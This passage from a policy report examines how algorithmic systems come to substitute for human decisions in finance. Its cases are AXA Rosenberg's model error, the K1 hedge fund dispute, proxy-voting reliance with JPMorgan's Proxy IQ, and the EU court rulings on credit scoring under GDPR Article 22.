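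Disappointing returns are a poor warning signal. Suppose an error costs a fund 1 percentage point a year, and the gap between the fund's return and its benchmark normally varies with a standard deviation of 4 points. After *T* years, the standard error of the average gap is 4 ÷ √*T*. For the 1-point loss to be twice the standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance, the firm needs

*T* = (2 × 4 ÷ 1)² = 64 years

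AXA Rosenberg's error also began shortly before the 2008 financial crisis, which made market volatility a believable excuse.

A firm therefore has to examine the model directly. It can ask a separate team to recalculate a sample of portfolios, or compare an old version of the model with a new one, which is how the AXA Rosenberg employee found the mistake. It can also adapt the planted-error test for human reviewers by giving the software an invented set of shares with a very high industry risk. If the optimiser barely reduces the position when that risk doubles, something is wrong with the link between the risk figures and the optimiser.

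These two cases can't show how often such failures happen, because regulators only bring cases about errors they learn of. Fund managers who rely on their own judgement also make mistakes, but those mistakes don't leave faulty code that someone could find later.

### What K1 was supposed to do

The K1 dispute began with a lunch in Dubai in March 2017, where Raffaele Costa of Tyndaris told the investor Samathur Li Kin-kan about a planned hedge fund that would use only AI to manage money, according to Insurance Journal's *Going to Court Over Losses When Robot Is to Blame* (2019). The Austrian company 42.cx had developed the fund's system, K1, to scan news and social media for signs of investor sentiment. K1 would use those signs to predict US stock index futures, contracts whose value follows an index, and send orders to a broker.

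Li wrote that the fund was "exactly my kind of thing". He eventually let K1 manage $2.5 billion, including $250 million of his own cash and the rest borrowed. He invested through the company MMWWVWM Limited, or VWM. Live trading started in December 2017.

On the morning of 14 February 2018, K1 placed an order for $1.5 billion of S&P 500 futures, predicting that the index would rise. The index fell after US inflation came in higher than expected, then recovered within hours. The fall triggered a stop-loss, a preset level at which the broker sells to limit losses. The stop-loss was 1.4%, or $21 million on this order, close to the reported loss of $20.5 million. The reported loss was about 8% of Li's own cash.

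VWM demanded that Tyndaris suspend trading. Tyndaris then sued VWM in the English High Court for about $3 million in unpaid fees. VWM counterclaimed for its losses of about $22 million (Simmons & Simmons, *AI-powered investments*, 2019), arguing that it had invested because Tyndaris had misrepresented K1's capabilities. The table sets out the main disagreements.

| Question | VWM's position | Tyndaris's position |
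|---|---|---|
| Who would set the stop-loss? | K1, every day, using its own "deep-learning capability" | People |
| When would K1 trade? | At the best times during the day | Trading on several signals was a later ambition |
| How well had Tyndaris tested K1? | Not thoroughly enough | Extensively, on past data and in live conditions |
| Did Costa oversell K1? | Yes, he exaggerated what it could do | No, and he never guaranteed that it would make money |

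VWM's lawyers also alleged that Costa had linked K1's technicians to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Daniel Mattes, the founder of 42.cx, told Bloomberg that none of his scientific advisers had worked on Deep Blue. One adviser had developed a Soviet chess program in the 1960s, but he said he had not worked on K1 specifically.

Mattes gave a third account of the stop-loss. He said that K1 was not designed to set one and produced only two kinds of sentiment signal, one for opening a position and one for changing or closing it, and that Tyndaris had to decide whether and how to act on them. Mattes had an interest in distancing his company from the loss. But if he was right, K1 was closer to decision support than its reputation suggested, and a person had chosen the rule that turned a brief fall in the index into a $20.5 million loss. The client would then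 have attributed a human decision to a machine, which is the reverse of decision substitution.

At trial, the court would also have considered how much human intervention was appropriate and whether Tyndaris had acted as a prudent manager. However, the parties settled in May 2020, according to Collyer Bristow's *How has AI impacted litigation?* (2025), so the court never ruled on these questions and the competing claims about K1 remain allegations.

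K1 differs from the cases in which errors surfaced late. Li watched it closely and complained about its trades, including how it took losses "on the chin" while waiting for the market to turn. The size of the February loss was obvious the same day. The problem was that he and Tyndaris had not settled in advance which decisions to leave to the machine.

### The case for forbidding overrides

Simmons & Simmons note that VWM wanted a fund that traded without human intervention, to keep out emotion and bias. A manager who promises this has to stop staff from changing trades they dislike. Such a rule makes sense even if the staff are usually right.

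A hypothetical model makes 100 trades a year. Ninety lose 0.1% of the fund each and ten gain 2% each, so the fund earns 20 − 9 = 11%, ignoring compounding. A manager cancels 20 of the trades. Seventeen would have lost money, so she was right 85% of the time, but the other three were among the ten big winners. Her overrides reduce the fund's return to 7 × 2 − 73 × 0.1 = 6.7%, which is 4.3 percentage points lower than if she had left the model alone.

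Overrides also make past results less informative. Testing a model on 20 years of prices shows how an investor would have done by following every trade, but it gives little indication of how she will do if she stops following the model when she loses confidence in it.

The February loss on K1 is a weak argument for human discretion, because nobody knew that morning that the index would recover. Somebody who ignored the stop-loss could have waited for the rebound, but if the index had fallen by 3% instead, holding on would have cost $45 million. VWM's lawyers called the threshold "crude and inappropriate", but people use stop-losses partly because they don't trust themselves to sell in time.

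A strict ban on overrides can exclude useful knowledge that the model lacks. In the trade-credit experiment described earlier, overrides improved decisions about customers the model had little information about. A fund manager might likewise know that a merger is about to make a company's published accounts misleading. She could add that information to the model's data under a written procedure, which would leave a record without letting her cancel trades on instinct.

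A ban on overriding trades should not prevent anyone from halting a broken model. AXA Rosenberg's clients needed someone to correct the code in June 2009, and would have gained little from a manager who second-guessed individual shares. A firm can tell staff to leave individual trades alone and still require them to stop the model when its portfolio exceeds a fixed limit, such as an industry weight 10 percentage points above the benchmark's.

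It is harder to tell when to stop a model that has learned its own rules. Anthony Todd, co-founder of the hedge fund firm Aspect Capital, told Bloomberg that machine learning can leave a manager without "any explicit hypothesis about market behavior". A manager who knows that a model buys cheap companies can check whether the shares it bought are cheap. Without such a hypothesis, she may not be able to tell whether a run of losses comes from a faulty model or bad luck. Aspect was experimenting with AI strategies before letting them invest clients' money.

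### Who is to blame for a model's trade

Some people argue that systems such as K1 create a responsibility gap, where a machine can cause harm for which no person is fairly to blame. The programmers did not choose the trade and may not have been able to foresee it, because the system adjusts its strategy as it learns. The manager executed the trade without forming a view on it. The client had agreed to stay out of such decisions. The Prindle Institute's *Establishing Liability in Artificial Intelligence* asks whether K1, its designers, Li or the salesman was at fault. Blaming K1 would not help Li, since he could not recover money from it.

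A Singapore court faced a simpler version of this problem in *B2C2 v Quoine*, where it had to decide how the law of mistake applied to trades made by software. The judge described the system as "largely deterministic" and looked at what the programmer had in mind when writing the relevant part. SCL's *Explainable machine learning* notes that there was no case law yet on how a court would treat machine learning. The programmer's intentions reveal less about a trade if the system learned its strategy from data after the programmer had finished.

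Even for ordinary software, knowing the programmer's state of mind is not always useful. The two programmers at AXA Rosenberg presumably thought that their code worked. The SEC asked whether the firm had checked its code properly, told clients the truth and followed its own procedures. It did not need to establish that anybody had intended the bad trades, and negligence was enough for two of the violations it found. At Two Sigma, the SEC relied on the firm's fiduciary duty and its failure to supervise an employee. Those duties apply to what people do before and after a trade, regardless of who or what selected it.

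These cases are a good reply to the claim that model-driven funds escape responsibility, but they were relatively easy ones. AXA Rosenberg concealed a known error, and Two Sigma left a known weakness open for years. Neither case shows what should happen when a firm tests a learning system carefully, describes it accurately and monitors it, and the system still loses a huge sum for reasons nobody can explain.

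It may be fair for the client to bear that loss. She bought a risky investment, and a human manager who takes reasonable care does not have to refund losses either. But this is convincing only if she understood what she was delegating. Simmons & Simmons recommend that managers write a document explaining the model, its data, its testing and the extent of human oversight. If Tyndaris and VWM had agreed on a document that stated who set the stop-loss, they would have had one fewer issue to dispute.

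Simmons & Simmons also doubt that "the computer did it" will persuade a court in the near future. A manager usually has to use reasonable care and skill, even with a system bought from another company. They think the system's operators should be able to explain, at least in general terms, how it works.

Most clients cannot inspect a model themselves. "We can't judge the codes," said Marcus Storr, who selects hedge funds for the German firm Feri Trust, so he looks at a manager's set-up and research capacity instead. AXA Rosenberg had misled clients about these things by claiming internal controls it had not put in place. The SEC settlement required the firm to extend its compliance rules to the company that built the model, let employees report problems anonymously, and hire an independent consultant with access to experts in quantitative investing. The consultant would review how the firm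 recorded errors, kept old versions of its code and described the coding process to investors.

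## Shareholder votes: from automatic reliance on proxy advisers to JPMorgan's AI

A share usually carries a vote on matters such as who sits on a company's board and how much its chief executive earns. When people invest through a fund, the fund's manager normally casts those votes for them. Over the past two decades, many managers have automatically voted as outside firms recommended unless somebody intervened. In January 2026, news broke that J.P. Morgan Asset Management was dropping those firms for its US voting and adopting its own AI system.

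### How a recommendation became a vote

Large managers own shares in thousands of companies, and most US companies hold their annual meetings in spring. J.P. Morgan Asset Management voted on 100,672 proposals at 10,182 meetings worldwide in 2025, according to its *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026). It had 31 specialists for this work, or one for about every 3,250 proposals, although portfolio managers and analysts helped.

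Proxy advisers sell research and recommendations on how to vote. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, control more than 90% of the market, according to A&O Shearman's *Proxy Advisory Firms Under Siege* (2026). They also offer software that fills in the ballots according to a policy the manager has chosen, either the adviser's standard one or one the manager wrote. The software can then submit the ballots automatically unless the manager changes something before the deadline.

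Brian Daly, who runs the SEC's Division of Investment Management, said in a January 2026 speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, that many managers use an adviser's recommendations as their default votes and that overriding any default takes effort. A manager with a pre-filled ballot can accept the recommendations by doing nothing, whereas the investor whose app recommended 70% in shares had to press "approve".

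US rules made this more attractive. In 2003, the SEC required managers who vote for clients to adopt policies for voting in the clients' interest and for handling conflicts of interest. A bank's fund arm has a conflict, for example, if it votes on the pay of a chief executive whose company the bank wants as a customer. The SEC said a manager could show that a vote was free of conflict by following a preset policy based on an independent third party's recommendations.

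In 2004, SEC staff sent letters to ISS and a smaller adviser, Egan-Jones, explaining how managers could rely on such firms. Daly called the letters "something of a road map" for outsourcing votes. He also conceded that the SEC had been slow to react when managers began to outsource ordinary votes that involved no conflict.

The rules never required managers to follow ISS, or even to vote every time. The SEC wrote in 2003 that a manager might reasonably abstain if voting would cost the client more than it was worth. But a manager who followed an independent adviser's recommendation had a ready defence if anyone questioned her motives, while one who relied on her own judgement had to justify it.

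### Separating influence from agreement

In *The Realities of Robo-Voting* (2018), the American Council for Capital Formation, a pro-business group critical of proxy advisers, counted 175 asset managers that voted with ISS more than 95% of the time. Together they managed over $5 trillion.

High agreement with ISS is weak evidence of reliance on it, because most votes are uncontroversial. ISS opposed only 11.6% of director candidates at large and mid-sized US companies in the first half of 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026). A manager who ignored ISS and backed every candidate would therefore have agreed with it 88.4% of the time. A manager who backed every candidate ISS supported and opposed just 57% of those it opposed would have reached 95%.

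Differences in voting results are also ambiguous evidence of proxy advisers' influence. Shareholders hold an annual, non-binding "say-on-pay" vote on executives' pay. In 2026, average support was 94.4% when ISS was in favour and 73.5% when it was against. Cooley warns that this is only a correlation. ISS argued in 2012 that its recommendations match many votes because investors share its principles. If a pay plan is outrageous, ISS and the shareholders may reject it independently.

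Malenko and Shen (2018) explained a way round this problem in a letter to the SEC about their 2016 paper *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*. In 2010 and 2011, ISS first screened each company's pay plan by looking at shareholder returns. If the one-year and three-year returns were both below the industry median, ISS examined the plan in depth. Otherwise it usually approved the plan without deep analysis.

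Companies just below the median are much like those just above it, and chance largely determines which side a company lands on. Shareholders had no reason of their own to treat the two groups differently, but companies just below the median faced a tougher review and were more likely to receive a negative recommendation. A sudden drop in support for pay plans at the median would therefore probably be due to the recommendations. If shareholders had merely shared ISS's opinions, support would have changed gradually as returns got worse.

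The researchers' graphs show about a 20-point rise in the share of negative recommendations at the line and about a 5-point fall in average support. Most companies just below the line still got a positive recommendation, so the extra negative ones had to account for the whole fall:

effect of a negative recommendation = 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25

A negative recommendation therefore reduced support by about 25 percentage points. A formal estimate gave the same result and put the rise in negative recommendations at 15 points. Malenko and Shen found no such drop in 2012, after ISS abandoned the screen, or in votes on directors, for which ISS had not used it. Chief executives' pay did not jump at the cutoff either.

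The main estimate comes from 403 proposals close to the cutoff, so the true effect could be well above or below 25 points. It also covers two years and one kind of vote. The raw gap in votes between plans that ISS supported and those it opposed was nearly the same size in later years, which suggests, but does not prove, that the influence lasted.

ISS can influence shareholders' votes without replacing their judgement. The result amounts to a pass-through of about 0.25 across all shareholders, but this average does not show how many followed ISS automatically. The effect was stronger at companies with more institutional investors who held small stakes or traded often. These investors have little reason to do their own research, so at least some of the influence was probably automatic.

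Even a non-binding vote can change what companies do. Malenko and Shen cite a study of UK companies in which about 80% of those with more than 20% dissent on pay removed controversial terms. ISS also reviews the board's response when support falls below 70%, and may oppose directors if it considers the response inadequate. Plans that ISS backed averaged 93% support in Malenko and Shen's sample, so if a negative recommendation lowered support by 25 points, a typical company would fall just below that threshold. ISS's own advice would then have helped trigger a review that could lead it to oppose the company's directors.

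Proxy advisers exert some of their influence before any vote. Companies design pay plans to win a favourable recommendation, according to the Manhattan Institute's *Proxy Advisory Firms*. A study of voting results would miss this influence, because the proposals that reach shareholders already reflect the advisers' preferences.

### Critics and defenders of "robovoting"

Critics call the automatic use of an adviser's recommendations "robovoting". They say the recommendations contain mistakes, apply the same standards to very different companies and may be biased, since ISS also sells governance advice to companies. One error can affect many investors' votes. ISS had over 1,600 institutional clients when Malenko and Shen wrote their paper.

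The complaint that proxy advisers apply uniform standards is disputed. *Shareholder Votes and Proxy Advisors* (Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch, 2013) found that advisers were more likely to oppose pay plans at companies with poor performance and high executive pay, and did not appear to take a one-size-fits-all approach.

Defenders reply that managers know what they are buying. Malenko and Malenko's *Proxy Advisory Firms: The Economics of Selling Information to Voters* quotes a US government report describing institutional investors as "free to choose whether and how to employ proxy advisory firms". A manager who studies ISS's policy, adopts it and tells her clients has openly delegated the voting.

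Reading every ballot can also cost more than it returns. An index fund with $200 million invested in 500 companies would have 5,000 votes to cast each year at ten proposals per company, which is about J.P. Morgan's average. Spending 15 minutes on each would take 1,250 hours and cost $100,000 at $80 an hour. If the fund charges 0.05% a year, its entire fee income is $100,000. Its small stake would almost never change a result, and if it did, most of the benefit would go to other shareholders.

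This makes following an adviser sensible for each manager, but it can still make the overall result worse. Suppose three managers with equal stakes each judge a proposal correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

An adviser who is right 75% of the time would improve each manager's record. But if all three follow the adviser, the majority is also right only 75% of the time, compared with 78% when they decide independently. With eleven independent managers, the majority would be right 92% of the time. Real managers read the same company filings and make some of the same mistakes, so the advantage of independence is smaller. Malenko and Malenko reach a similar conclusion from a more detailed model, in which an adviser makes voting better informed only if its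 information is accurate enough. Otherwise, shareholders rely on it too much and do too little research.

The fund's investors may not have agreed to any of this. They own the fund, but Tsu and Wang (2026) point out in *Shareholder Engagement* that investment advisers usually make the voting decisions and often follow proxy advisers. Some managers now let investors choose among several voting policies, which makes the delegation more open. Daly suggested that index funds and funds run by models could instead vote less or not at all. He said many of their managers vote only because it seems safer than abstaining. Abstaining saves money, but if many funds abstained, the shareholders who still voted would have more power over companies that the funds partly own.

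### Removing the reward for reliance

SEC staff withdrew the two letters in 2018. In August 2019, the SEC advised managers to consider checking a sample of pre-filled votes before the software cast them. In July 2020, it also asked them to consider whether their automated voting would take into account new information that a company published after an adviser had filled in the ballot, and whether they had told clients how much of the process they had automated.

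Earlier US rules had also rewarded reliance on credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulations let brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds and restricted money market funds to highly rated debt, and bank capital rules created similar incentives. An investor who bought a mortgage security with the top rating, AAA, could therefore satisfy a regulator without studying the mortgages. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their regulations and substitute other standards of creditworthiness. Investors still use ratings because judging a bond from scratch remains expensive. Proxy advice also spares investors the expense of doing their own analysis, so withdrawing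 the 2004 letters was unlikely to end reliance on it.

The SEC also tried to regulate the advisers themselves. *Proxy advisor influence to decline?*, by the consultancy Guerdon Associates, says that rules from July 2020 required advisers to send recommendations to companies at the same time as to investors, and to tell investors when a company disputed one. The SEC repealed parts of these rules in 2022. In July 2025, a federal appeals court ruled that proxy advice is not a "solicitation" of votes, which removed the SEC's main legal basis for regulating it.

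On 11 December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that accused ISS and Glass Lewis of promoting "radical politically-motivated agendas" (Adams, 2026, *A Turning Point For Proxy Advisors*). The order told the SEC to consider whether proxy advisers should register as investment advisers. It also raised the questions of whether managers breach their fiduciary duty by following advice based on non-financial factors, including diversity and environmental policies, and whether managers who use the same adviser might legally count as a group acting together, which could oblige them to disclose their combined holdings.

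The order objects both that managers follow advisers without thinking and that the advice is too left-wing. A manager who automatically votes with company executives exercises no more judgement than one who automatically votes with ISS, but little in the order applies to her. Texas and several other states passed laws with a similar slant, requiring extra disclosures when an adviser recommends voting against management. By November 2026, courts had temporarily blocked the laws in Texas, Kansas, Indiana and Oklahoma, according to A&O Shearman.

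Federal agencies have put more pressure on proxy advisers. In April 2026, the Department of Labor said that firms whose advice reaches workplace pension plans may owe those plans fiduciary duties. In August, the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter that had given ISS some reassurance about antitrust law. *SEC's Daly Renews Call for Engagement on Advisers Voting Proxies*, from the law firm Dechert, reports that SEC staff were still working on policy for managers' votes in July.

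### What JPMorgan replaced

JPMorgan's decision to stop relying on outside proxy advisers for its US votes became public on 7 January 2026. In an internal memo quoted in The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes with Its Feet on Proxy Advisors*, the firm wrote that it was the first large manager to do so. The memo introduced Proxy IQ, an AI tool that collects and analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings. Fortune (2026) reported that the firm would rely solely on this "AI-driven voting platform".

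The firm's own documents describe a smaller role for AI. According to J.P. Morgan Asset Management, the AI helps to assess filings, gather data and summarise research on US meetings, while stewardship specialists and investment staff make the decisions. Its staff stopped seeing proxy advisers' recommendations during the 2025 season. Since 1 April 2026, the firm has used no outside adviser's research in the United States, except where it has a conflict of interest or must delegate a vote for regulatory reasons.

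J.P. Morgan Asset Management still uses outside firms for some of its voting work. Its *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026) state that independent voting services administer its voting instructions for all companies. These services may also decide votes on shares that only certain index-tracking portfolios hold. For companies outside the United States, its staff may still read third-party research. When the firm has a conflict of interest, for instance because JPMorgan's investment bank is advising on a merger, it may hand the decision to an independent party. An in-house tool cannot provide that independence, so the reasoning behind the 2003 rule still applies to these votes.

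Wells Fargo announced an internal voting system later in January. D.F. King's *The Debriefing* (2026) describes both banks' systems as AI-powered. It also reports that Glass Lewis plans to move from its standard voting policy towards customised services, and that ISS now judges environmental and social proposals case by case. Support for pay plans in the 2026 season still differed by 21 points depending on ISS's recommendation. Two managers' departures would probably not have changed this gap much, even if ISS's influence had caused all of it.

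### Whether the manager decides again

J.P. Morgan's staff exercise judgement in some prominent cases. Before Tesla's 2025 vote on a pay plan worth up to $1 trillion to its chief executive, they met the company four times and questioned how easily he could earn the first payments. They eventually supported the plan. They opposed Citigroup's pay plan, which received 91.5% support. Disagreements among portfolio managers also split the firm's vote on 2,198 proposals that year. However, the firm chose which cases to publicise, and these decisions came before it fully switched to its own US research.

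Routine votes get less attention. Many of the firm's guidelines prescribe a vote in advance, and staff who want to depart from one must have their reasons reviewed and recorded. This is a sensible protection against favouritism, but it also makes following a guideline easier than overriding it, much as a pre-filled ballot does. However, J.P. Morgan wrote the policy itself, and clients can read it. If clients understand that the policy settles most routine votes, the firm is openly delegating those decisions to it.

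The AI's summaries are harder for clients to assess. Suppose a manager opposes any pay plan that guarantees a large payout to a dismissed chief executive. If the AI's summary of a plan omits such a guarantee, she may approve the plan while believing she has applied her own policy. The omission would then have determined her vote, even though the AI made no recommendation. The German savings bank's experience suggests that reviewers may add little to a model's accuracy when they have only the information it has already used.

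Daly told managers to imagine an AI agent that reads hundreds of company filings and produces voting recommendations almost for free. He added that people would need to review its output and that AI should enhance human judgement without replacing it. But cheaper recommendations do not shorten the review. The index fund in the earlier example would still need 1,250 hours to spend 15 minutes on each vote. The economic pressure that led managers to accept ISS's recommendations unread will also apply to an AI's recommendations.

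In-house systems could still improve on a market with two dominant advisers. If managers write their own policies and analyse filings separately, one adviser's mistake will affect fewer votes. That benefit will shrink if their systems run on the same few language models and misread the same clauses.

Companies are also likely to adapt. *Will Curbs on Proxy Advisors Make Shareholder Votes Less Predictable?* (Gonzalez-Sussman, Berenblat and Cohen, 2026) advises them to consider how AI models might read their disclosures. Clearer explanations would help human readers too, but a company could also test different wordings on a chatbot until it gives a flattering summary of a weak argument for a pay plan.

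J.P. Morgan could adapt the planted-error test to find out how much its staff depend on the summaries. It could remove an important clause from the summary given to some staff, let everyone consult the original filing, and compare the two groups' provisional votes. The firm would then correct the summaries before casting any real votes.

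## Credit scores: the SCHUFA ruling on when a score is itself the decision

A loan applicant does not choose the agency that scores her, whereas people whose fund manager follows a proxy adviser have at least chosen the fund. She may hear of the agency only after a bank turns her down. In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that producing such a score can itself be a decision about her, even though the bank formally decides whether to lend. The ruling also matters to investors, because an investment platform can use a score to decide who may buy a product.

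### One refusal, two companies

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information about consumers' creditworthiness. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and uses the group's past behaviour to calculate, for example, the probability that that person will repay a loan. The Court of Justice of the EU's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned a woman, OQ. A lender had refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA.

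OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase some that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU court how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

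Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies if three conditions hold:

- there is a decision;
- the decision rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person;
- the decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way.

The EU court reads this right as a prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must still let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

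SCHUFA's defence divided these conditions between itself and the lender. SCHUFA said it had processed the data automatically but had not made a decision. The lender had made a decision, but that decision was not solely automated if an employee had considered the application.

### Why the score counted

The judges noted that the GDPR does not define "decision", but that one of its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, says a decision "may include a measure" that significantly affects someone. They concluded that the term was broad enough to cover the calculation of a credit score. The calculation was plainly automated. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. The judges therefore held that the score played a "determining role", and that producing it was an automated decision wherever a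 lender "draws strongly" on it.

The judges also considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ, because it would not be the decision-maker, and the lender could not explain it, because lenders generally don't know how the agency calculated it.

The SCHUFA ruling is the clearest statement of decision substitution in law, because it depends on what settled the outcome, not on who signed the refusal. More debatably, it also attributes a decision to the company that made the tool. If SCHUFA gives an applicant a 93% chance of repaying, a bank that requires 90% will lend to her and a bank that requires 95% will not. SCHUFA chose neither cut-off, so it can reasonably say the banks are exercising judgement. But a bank exercises that judgement once, when it sets its policy. If it then applies the cut-off mechanically,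 nobody there considers the individual applicant, and only the score distinguishes her from the next one.

The ruling meant that SCHUFA needed one of the exceptions to produce its scores lawfully. The Wiesbaden court thought only one German law might authorise the scoring, and that law regulated how companies use scores, not how agencies produce them. The court had serious doubts about whether the law was compatible with Article 22, and the EU judges left that question for it to check.

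### How strongly is "strongly"?

The judgment sets no threshold for "strongly" and gives no figures to support "almost all cases". A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law site, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding by the Wiesbaden court. Different evidence about lenders could lead to a different result.

Refusal rates alone are weak evidence, for the same reason that frequent agreement with ISS is. Suppose a bank refuses 190 of 200 applicants with insufficient scores, or 95%. If its loan officers would have refused 160 of those 190 anyway because of low incomes or existing debts, the score changed only 30 outcomes. A better test would compare applicants just above and just below the bank's cut-off, as Malenko and Shen did with companies on either side of ISS's. If the bank refuses 95% of those just below it and 15% of those just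 above, the score probably accounts for most of the 80-percentage-point gap.

A court might not require such a test. A bank that reads only the score draws strongly on it, even if a full review would also have led to refusal. The judgment does not specify whether drawing strongly on a score means that the score changed the outcome or only that the bank considered nothing else.

The ruling also makes the agency's legal position depend on how its customers use the score, so the same score could count as a decision at one bank but not at another. An agency could ask lenders to promise not to rely on the score alone, but such a promise would be weak evidence of what their staff do.

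The court also did not say how lenders can stay outside Article 22. It would presumably be enough for a loan officer to examine the applicant's income and savings and sometimes approve a loan despite a low score, but probably not for the officer to sign every refusal. If the lender instead fed the score into its own software along with other data, the score might be less decisive, but the lender's own decision would then be automated and Article 22 would apply to the lender. Even a real review might not improve the lending, as the experiments with bankers showed.

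### What explanation the person is owed

The second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), was decided on 27 February 2025. An Austrian operator had refused a customer known as CK a mobile phone contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The information the agency later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. The agency said only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

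An Austrian court held in 2019 that the agency had told CK too little or had failed to justify withholding more. The agency disclosed nothing more, and the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, so CK went to court again, this time in Vienna. The court's appointed expert thought CK needed the formula and the value assigned to her for each factor. So that CK could check these, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

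The EU judges instead held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step would not be enough, because most people could not follow either. One acceptable method might be to tell her how far the result would have changed if her data had been different.

An applicant might need 60 points and have 52, and the agency might tell her that two more years at her current address would have earned her the other eight. She can then check whether it has the right date for her last move and dispute the score if it doesn't. But such an explanation can be selective. If being five years older would also have earned her eight points, the agency may choose to mention only the address. The judges offered this kind of explanation as a possibility and left the Vienna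 court to decide whether it would be sufficient for CK.

A company can no longer refuse an explanation merely by citing trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against those of the person asking and decides how much that person may see. The judges held that Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret.

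The GDPR guarantees this explanation "at least" for automated decisions covered by Article 22, so an agency can argue that it owes less if the lender did not draw strongly on the score. The applicant may need the lender's records to answer that argument, but she does not have them.

### Why reasons matter

The Court treats an explanation mainly as a means of contesting a decision. Someone who doesn't know why a lender refused her can't tell which fact to dispute. Mistakes in credit scores are also unusually persistent, because the same wrong entry can lead every lender that buys the score to refuse her.

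Applicants may want reasons for a score even when the data are correct. The score is based on what similar people have done, and an applicant may be able to explain why the comparison doesn't fit her. For example, she may have moved house four times in five years because her employer kept transferring her. If she knows that the moves counted against her, she can explain them.

The Court did not require publication of the whole formula, and there are good arguments against publishing it. One is that human bankers have always generalised about customers, and the reasons they gave were not always the real ones. A complicated model might also approve some people whom a simpler, more explainable one would refuse, and detailed reasons can help applicants manipulate their scores. These arguments are less persuasive against telling a rejected applicant which facts lowered her score most.

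Reasons alone, however, have limited value. An applicant can correct a wrong address, but she can hardly dispute a statistical finding that people who move often are more likely to default. For her explanation about the transfers to help, a reviewer must listen to it and have the authority to depart from the score.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in British law and took full effect on 5 February 2026. It generally allows significant automated decisions, but sets tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. The company must tell people about any significant automated decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

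These safeguards apply if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far profiling produced the decision. It would therefore be hard to argue that an officer who sees only a credit score is meaningfully involved. With Parliament's approval, ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), produced with the law firm Shoosmiths, says that human review must be more than token and should be timely and competent.

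The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services, under which a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity "to accept, reject or influence" it. If an officer approved everything unread, her decisions would not count as entirely automated, because she had the opportunity to do otherwise. They should still count as automated under the test for companies, which depends on what she contributed.

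The SCHUFA ruling does not bind British courts, and the Act does not settle whether the relevant decision is the bank's refusal or the agency's score. A careful bank officer provides meaningful involvement only if the decision is the refusal, because no human took part in producing the score.

### The EU's proposed changes

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to amend Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package intended to simplify EU digital law. The amendment would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed when an exception applies. It would also specify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. Without that clarification, a bank that employs loan officers may struggle to show that automation is necessary.

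AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) describes the proposal as a move away from a general ban. Domínguez de Olazábal's *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (2026) warns that companies could justify automation simply because their business model depends on it. Barczentewicz's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) favours looser rules and describes the point about necessity as the proposal's most useful clarification of Article 22.

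The member states, which negotiate through the Council, have been more cautious. Their first draft appeared to drop the changes to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A May 2026 draft (Council of the EU, 2026) amended the article but kept the "right not to be subject" wording. As Barczentewicz explains, this preserves the prohibition recognised in the SCHUFA case, while the clarification about contracts survives only in a recital, which guides interpretation but lacks an article's binding force. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, and talks with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament has agreed its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing Article 22 applies until the two sides agree on a text.

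Another part of the package could weaken the right to an explanation. CK's right to one is part of the GDPR's right of access, and the Commission wants to let companies refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. A rejected applicant who wants evidence for a lawsuit might then get nothing. Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute applied the Commission's amendments to four past workplace cases, including one in which Uber drivers had used access requests to get information about automated decisions. They concluded that workers would find it harder to get similar results, according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*. The Council's May draft would allow a refusal on these grounds only if the company could show that the person making the request had an abusive intention.

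### What the AI Act adds

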